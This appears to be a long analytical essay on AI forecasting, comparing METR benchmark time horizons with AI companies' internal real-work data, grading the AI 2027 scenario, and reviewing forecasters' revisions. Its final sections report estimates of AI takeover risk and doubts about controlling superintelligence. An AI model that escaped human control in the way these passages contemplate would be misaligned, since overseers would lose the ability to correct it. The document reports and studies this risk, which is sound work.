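OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This matters a lot because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers went from delegating equal numbers of these two kinds of task to delegating 30% monitoring and 70% coding, the overall success rate would fall from 52% to 41% with no change in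 the AI. The rate would rise instead if researchers learned which tasks to avoid delegating.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This need not contradict the success rates, because the intern works under human direction. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes cuts the success rate by more than half.

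### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks and forecasts imply. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a public summary of the model's design and testing, dated October 13 on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. All the figures are for 80% success.

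| Horizon for comparison | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from ECI scores, matched by model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from ECI scores, best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing this by the ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above, and it helps that data from two companies give similar results.

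Converting ECI scores into hours relies on a curve fitted to models that also have a METR time horizon. This gives estimates for models METR has not tested, but it magnifies errors. With the formula Ho and colleagues fitted, a five-point error on the public index would roughly double or halve the estimated horizon.

Slow adoption can't explain the gap, at least at OpenAI, where the median researcher in October used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly mislead people about both current capabilities and future growth.

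### What else could explain the gap?

Naam's essay lists three objections: the ECI may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, and some real tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the ECI is a good reason to doubt the largest ratios. METR's November update put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 40 hours. METR has found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter, which would put these models at about 7 to 10 hours. The September figure of 26.7 hours is far above that range, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high. The matched comparison is closer to METR's measurements. It implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, and using METR's measurements instead of the ECI would give a ratio of about 33 to 50.

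Measuring the gap in hours may still exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, an AI with a 12-minute horizon needs to improve only a little to reach 30 minutes. The remaining gap, from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours, is a factor of 13, compared with a factor of 33 from 12 minutes.

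Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is ahead. The company reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

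But a lead for Anthropic would do little to explain the matched ratio, which compares OpenAI's models with work done by OpenAI's models. To explain a 33-fold gap, the lead would have to be five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, but in November OpenAI's best model was one of the two highest-scoring on the ECI. The gap between benchmarks and real work could still be smaller at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, though Naam argues that it should.

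The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, or leave out information the task requires. METR's suite has few impossible tasks, since people have completed most of the tasks in it. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Correcting the October figures for a 15% share raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33, which halves the gap. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks. With 15% impossible, it rises from 2.2 hours to 3.5, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

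Another possible explanation is that the two sets of data measure human time differently. METR times contractors who are new to a project, and on METR's own software these contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its systems, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. This would shrink a 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold. The evidence for this conversion is thin because it comes from one small experiment.

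If much of the 33-fold gap comes from different ways of timing people rather than from AI doing worse, the gap does not make METR's measurements wrong. But Naam's practical warning would still hold. People who use METR's chart to predict the automation of research would be misled, because the AI has to replace researchers who know the project.

### Tasks that call for judgment

OpenAI's data still come from tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Kinniment and colleagues tried to test the kind of judgment that people are less likely to delegate.

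In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings are evidence of progress, but they do not give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

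A single model can be very strong on checkable tasks and weak on open-ended ones. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (2026) included a conceptual reasoning benchmark and a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

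*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to the research taste that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs. Claude Opus 4.6 generated proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers had reported strong confidence in their judgments. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

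With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the test barely distinguishes the model from a coin toss. The test also treats human preferences as correct, although people may all favor the same bad idea. A better test would be to carry out the proposals and see which ones worked, but this would be slow and expensive, which is why benchmark designers avoid such tasks.

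Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early results from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI staff also complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the first stage of training a model, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If AI is starting to contribute ideas to leading models, its current weakness in judgment may not last.

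### Timing developers with and without AI

A more direct way to test whether AI helps with real work is to give people their usual tasks, allow AI on a random subset, and compare the times. METR's early-2025 trial did this and found that AI slowed experienced developers by about 20% on projects they knew well. The chart was already showing rapid progress by then. Around the same time, METR estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly two hours.

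Newer tools sped developers up. METR's follow-up trial measured speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which are probably underestimates because developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, AI saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer leaves the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, to avoid having to do them without AI, the measured saving is zero.

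Working with several agents at once causes a different problem. A developer who used to finish one task an hour might now run three agents together and finish three tasks in 90 minutes. Each task takes 50% longer from start to finish, so a trial that records the time for each task would show AI slowing the developer down, even though the developer's output has doubled.

METR has explored alternatives, such as automatically analyzing records of developers' work with agents. For now, the most direct evidence on real work has become weaker just as forecasters need it more. The trials show that performance on real work moved in the same direction as the benchmarks, but they can't show whether it moved as fast.

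### What does the gap do to a date?

Suppose a milestone requires AI to complete real tasks that take a working month (167 hours) with 80% success. A forecaster extrapolating from mid-October 2026 could start from the benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours or the real-work horizon of 12 minutes, which is 33 times shorter. Reaching 167 hours would take 4.7 doublings from the benchmark horizon and 9.7 from the real-work horizon.

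| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date of month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 6.6 hours | 3.6 months | March 2028 |
| Real work, 12 minutes | 3.6 months | September 2029 |
| Real work, 12 minutes | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| Real work, 12 minutes | 7.2 months | August 2032 |

If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the real-work horizon stays 33 times shorter and reaches any given length, whether a working month or a working year, 18 months later. If both doubled every two months, the delay would shrink to ten months.

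If real-work horizons double half as fast as benchmark horizons, the gap grows from 33-fold to about 105-fold after one year. The delay is then longer for more distant milestones, at about four and a half years for a horizon of one working month and about five and a half years for one working year.

Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, the 80% horizon also rose slowly, from about 13 minutes in March to about 16 in October. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months over the same period, only somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. Impossible tasks could account for much of the difference between the two horizons' growth, because they hold down the 80% horizon even when the AI is improving quickly. If they made up 15% of tasks in both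 March and October, the 50% horizon doubled about every four months and the 80% horizon about every seven.

The evidence for a gap in level is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a gap in growth. The growth data cover seven months at one company, and changes in what researchers delegate could have made growth look faster or slower than it was.

Some forecasts already allow for a constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons. Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder was an 80% horizon of one year on benchmark tasks. With a 33-fold gap, this corresponds to about 60 hours of real work, or a week and a half. Adding another 18 months to such a forecast would count the gap twice. However, a fixed threshold does not allow for a growing gap. If the gap reached 105-fold, the same threshold would correspond to only 19 hours of real work, and Kokotajlo would have to raise the threshold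 to require the same ability on real work.

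## How accurate have earlier extrapolations been?

AI forecasts now have a track record of up to four years. Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. The main exception is 2025, when progress fell short of the fastest forecasts, including *AI 2027*.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the numerical predictions in the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened since its publication in April 2025. For each prediction, they expressed the real pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, after a little over two months, so the real valuation grew at roughly 40% of the scenario's pace.

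| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category of prediction and then across categories, and estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Most of their qualitative predictions were more accurate. In 2025, as in the scenario, AI personal assistants were slow to gain users, while coding agents spread quickly.

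Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies, had the worst result, with a pace of 17%. Kokotajlo explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the group had overestimated uplift when it wrote the scenario, and that uplift had since grown about as fast as predicted from a lower starting point. For example, the scenario might start with AI making research 20% faster and add one percentage point a month, while the true figure starts at 12% and adds the same amount. The true figure would then take ten months to reach 22%, which the scenario reached in two. The pace would be 20%, even though both figures grew equally fast.

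The group converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline, which starts in April 2025. In the scenario, coding becomes automated around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the timeline begins. At 65% of that pace, it would take 1.75 ÷ 0.65 = 2.7 years, which gives December 2027. The table applies the same formula to other estimates of the pace.

| Pace | Source of the estimate | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
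|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Overall figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Overall figure, August | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | April 2027 | July 2028 |

The highest and lowest estimates from February use the same data but give dates for coding that are a year apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because 7 of their 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of capability. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for this moved the takeoff forecast from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

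In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for its forecasts. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. The largest error was in a survey measure of public concern about AI, which had not risen. The scenario also had China merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

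Part of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from changes in method. The group dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed one on SWE-bench, and its computing predictions for late 2025. With an unchanged method, progress between February and August would have had to run at about 92% of the scenario's pace to raise the overall figure that much.

The grade for uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, has changed even more. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario, a pace of about 125%. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and the new figure relies on METR's estimate for a single company. Much of the change therefore comes from better information about how much AI helps rather than from growth since February.

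The forecasters' most likely year was 2027, but their medians at publication were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that progress was slower than they expected. At 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder would arrive around November 2027, still ahead of those medians.

### Marking your own forecast

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant by each one, but they also decide which predictions count and what to compare them with. For example, progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the *AI 2027* model, but only 66% as fast as in the chart published with the scenario, which contained an error. Both comparisons are fair, but the first tests the model and the second tests the forecast readers saw in April 2025.

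Lifland and Kokotajlo sometimes chose the less flattering option, preferring the lower averages and grading uplift against their original, mistaken starting point. They also published a spreadsheet of the results. Still, their reputation depends heavily on this scenario, so outside checks are valuable.

An early assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that essentially everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. A delay of one month in six means progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace. That is higher than the forecasters' own grade, though these were the easiest predictions to verify.

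The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. Its owner works on AI adoption in Hamburg and has no connection with the AI Futures Project. AI agents gather the evidence, and the owner approves every change to a prediction's status.

| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

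The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of those that are neither "emerging" nor untestable. The tracker's main finding is that capabilities were mostly arriving later than predicted, while safety, security and governance problems were arriving earlier. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own, nearly a year before Agent-2 gains this ability in the scenario, in early 2027.

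The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. Finding vulnerabilities is a capability, so the example could just as well count as a capability that arrived early. Only four predictions were marked "behind", which is hard to reconcile with most capabilities running late unless many of the late ones are marked "emerging". The example does show that AI can be behind schedule on an ordinary coding benchmark and well ahead of schedule at hacking.

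### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about what would happen by the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, so their views were fairly close to those behind *AI 2027*. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

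| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
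| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with a large miss only on Cybench. Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should have contained it. The share that did was between 70% and 87% on the benchmarks, but only 58% on revenue.

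An outdated starting value explains some of the revenue error. The survey's figure for OpenAI was from August 2024, and the companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from $6.4 billion would give $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still submitting forecasts, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterward.

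### Which forecasters did best?

Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, have a poor record on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

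| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

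Across all topics, individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend algorithm. This is encouraging for extrapolation in general, but it is weaker evidence about AI because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

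Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they predicted for six months ahead generally took 6 to 18 months.

Todd's forecasts were mostly too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest's respondents had expected, and 94% in September 2026. Of five formal forecasts, three had results within his stated range, and the other two were far too low. Todd blames this partly on assuming a rate of progress halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, when the faster trend continued.

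The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes) in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasts of GDP and employment were more accurate. Todd and most others had expected AI to have no large effects on either by now, and it had none. Todd was not neutral in assessing the forecasts, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue by so much that someone else would probably have reached a similar conclusion about those.

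### Two revisions in opposite directions

In early 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt therefore lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

At that rate, horizons would reach a working week in July 2027, or in March 2027 if the extrapolation starts from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. The best models reached that horizon by November 2026. Greenblatt was right that progress had fallen short of the fastest expectations, but the forecast based on that shortfall underestimated how fast progress would be.

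By January 2026, the more cautious forecasters seemed to have been right. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed the most conservative dates to *AI 2027*, noted that three other contributors had moved much closer to its own estimate of 2032.

That same month, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

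The measurement alone was too uncertain to justify such a large change. But Opus 4.6 had also solved most of the longest tasks, and AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

By November, the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours, which is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's January median and at least 1.3 below the March guess. The January forecast has been closer so far, though later models may still reach the March guess by the end of the year. Cotra was right to raise the January forecast but may have raised it too far.

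Cotra had also chosen ten tasks for AI to achieve in 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about a 20% chance. On average, AI should achieve five of the ten by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate. Cotra counted roughly four by then in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably write a simple visual novel, and it had produced publishable mathematics, though perhaps not a publishable paper. It was far from able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected.

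### What can a good record show?

An accurate forecast for the next year or two is good evidence that the forecaster measured the trend correctly and that it still holds. The date of automated research also depends on how capable AI must be to automate research, and short-term results do not test that threshold. Lifland and Jurkovic chose very different thresholds for the original *AI 2027* model, so they could have predicted every horizon through 2026 equally well and still given dates more than two years apart.

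In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the short-term benchmark questions as people who expected it later. This makes sense because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that this progress will lead to machines that can replace people.

The 2022 tournament gave a similar result for risk. Participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. The accuracy scores combine AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and green technology, so they are weak evidence about people who were right on AI in particular. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

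The post on Second Thoughts that prompted Kokotajlo's explanation argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, messier change make similar predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland replied that useful evidence would appear earlier but would need careful interpretation. Both points can be right, because some observations distinguish the two views much better than others.

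Suppose a reader considers the explosive and gradual views equally likely. If benchmarks had an 80% chance of staying on trend through 2026 under the explosive view and 70% under the gradual one, seeing them stay on trend would raise the probability of the explosive view only from 50% to 53%. If AI had a 20% chance of greatly speeding up its own development by late 2026 under the explosive view and 5% under the gradual one, seeing this happen would raise that probability from 50% to 80%. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence of this second kind, so it matters a lot whether the estimate is correct.

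The tracker's 53 predictions are also far from independent, because a single strong model can raise benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue together. A long list of successful predictions can therefore look like stronger evidence than it is.

Forecasters also tend to choose questions with clear answers so that they can score their forecasts later. Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. For that reason, Cotra did not automatically raise the odds of more extreme milestones when progress on the ten tasks ran ahead of schedule. Automating research involves many hard-to-specify tasks, but the forecasts scored so far include very few of them.

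## Do current projections point to later dates?

Most forecasters expect later dates than the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence that December. Their dates for these milestones are later by anything from months to more than a decade. But they are not later than the same forecasters' dates from a year ago, and those who have revised their dates since January 2026 have moved them earlier, some by several years. The belief that timelines are getting later comes from 2025, when forecasters were pushing their dates back.

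### Kokotajlo and Lifland, there and back

Two of the people who wrote the scenario have the longest public record of revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median forecasts for AGI, which the group defines as a TED-AI. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

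| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | 2070 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 (Lifland), August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some early entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, comes from a 30% chance he gave for 2040. Even so, the delays both men added in 2025 are small compared with the decades they had already taken off their forecasts.

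Kokotajlo and Lifland had different reasons for moving their forecasts to later dates in 2025. Kokotajlo first moved from 2027 to 2028 in February, before the scenario was published. Lifland and Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI would still lack important abilities after it had mastered the benchmarks, and he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining had made him receptive to the argument. Lifland moved in July because of the corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. He then moved to 2035 because of early results from the group's next model.

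In 2026 both reversed direction. The April revision was based mainly on new time horizons, but the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did. The group reasoned that if nobody at these companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do think so must be some evidence for it.

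Between January and August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029, nearly four years away, to November 2027, 15 months away. The forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August also show how much the three forecasters' uncertainty differs.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
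| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three projections' 10th percentiles are five months apart, and their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. All three give very early automation a real chance, but they differ in how long automation could take if the current trend fails.

Much of this disagreement is about how far to trust the model. Kokotajlo adopted its result almost unchanged, moving it one month earlier because *AI 2027* seemed to be roughly on track. Lifland again set his forecast later than the model's, for much the same reasons as in December. Halstead found the model overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Halstead also saw preliminary results from P-Zero Research as a reason to expect earlier dates. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts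 in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

The November 10 revision went much further. All the authors now expected a SAR in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's median for a TED-AI had been 2035 in January, so even 35% is a big change for him. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence.

Some of the movement during 2026 may come from a change in what the group is forecasting. Since August, it has forecast what would happen if AI progress went as fast as technically feasible. Before then, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, though Lifland and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had assumed the forecasts excluded slowdowns. Leaving out slowdowns makes a forecast earlier even if nothing has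 changed in AI.

Mowshowitz thinks the November revisions were in the right direction but should have come months sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their faster pace. Kokotajlo's record gives this complaint some support. He moved his AGI median later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then moved it earlier three times. If a forecaster takes full account of each piece of news, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so runs in one direction suggest that he reacted too little each time. But seven revisions are not many, and progress did fall short of expectations in 2025 and then speed up.

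### What the newspapers got wrong

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for what the Guardian's headline called AI's "possible destruction of humanity". He had moved his forecast later, but by less than the newspapers suggested.

According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the scenario's date of 2027, which was a most likely year, with the new model's prediction at median settings. The median is later than the most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecaster's views have not changed. The newspapers also mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the default settings were Lifland's.

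These mistakes can exaggerate the delay in the AGI medians. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Measuring from mid-2027 instead makes the delay three and a half years. Comparing mid-2027 with Lifland's new median of January 2035 makes it seven and a half years, although Lifland's own median moved by only three and a half.

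The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview published on November 16 (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. He said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover over the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and described the danger as severe even over the next 6 to 12 months.

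The 10% includes the possibility that companies slow down. Christiano said the risk is significantly higher if they go ahead at full speed without precautions. He thinks no current approach to controlling a superintelligence has better than even odds of working. His figures suggest a risk of about 17% if there is a one-third chance of superintelligence within the year and people then lose control of it half the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster at full speed, but that figure covers the whole course of development, not just the next twelve months.

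These numbers are personal judgments that Christiano reached quickly, and he meant "more like 10% than 1%" only to convey the order of magnitude. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that METR's findings influenced Christiano, as did the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. In a lecture in Toronto a week before the interview, Christiano had called takeover a high risk within three years.

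### Other revisions since METR's report

Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted that interview, has moved his forecast earlier by about as much as anyone. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human researchers at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

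Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from high school competitions, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either. Patel thinks these abilities matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method works.

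The analogy with mathematics is weaker for checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof with little compute, but a company often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. How far the lesson from mathematics applies to AI research therefore depends on how much compute is available for experiments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader objects that AI is far less useful in an ordinary job. Patel partly agrees, conceding that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

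Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious than the AI Futures Project, giving a SAR in 2027 a bit less than a 50% chance. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year, or only if they don't.

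Two founders of Google DeepMind also give early dates. Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In October, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". Hassabis's standard for AGI is demanding, since it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities.

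These forecasts are not fully independent. Christiano, Patel, and Lifland and colleagues all cite the same METR report. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also helped Patel with significant parts of his essay. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, several of these forecasters are wrong for the same reason.

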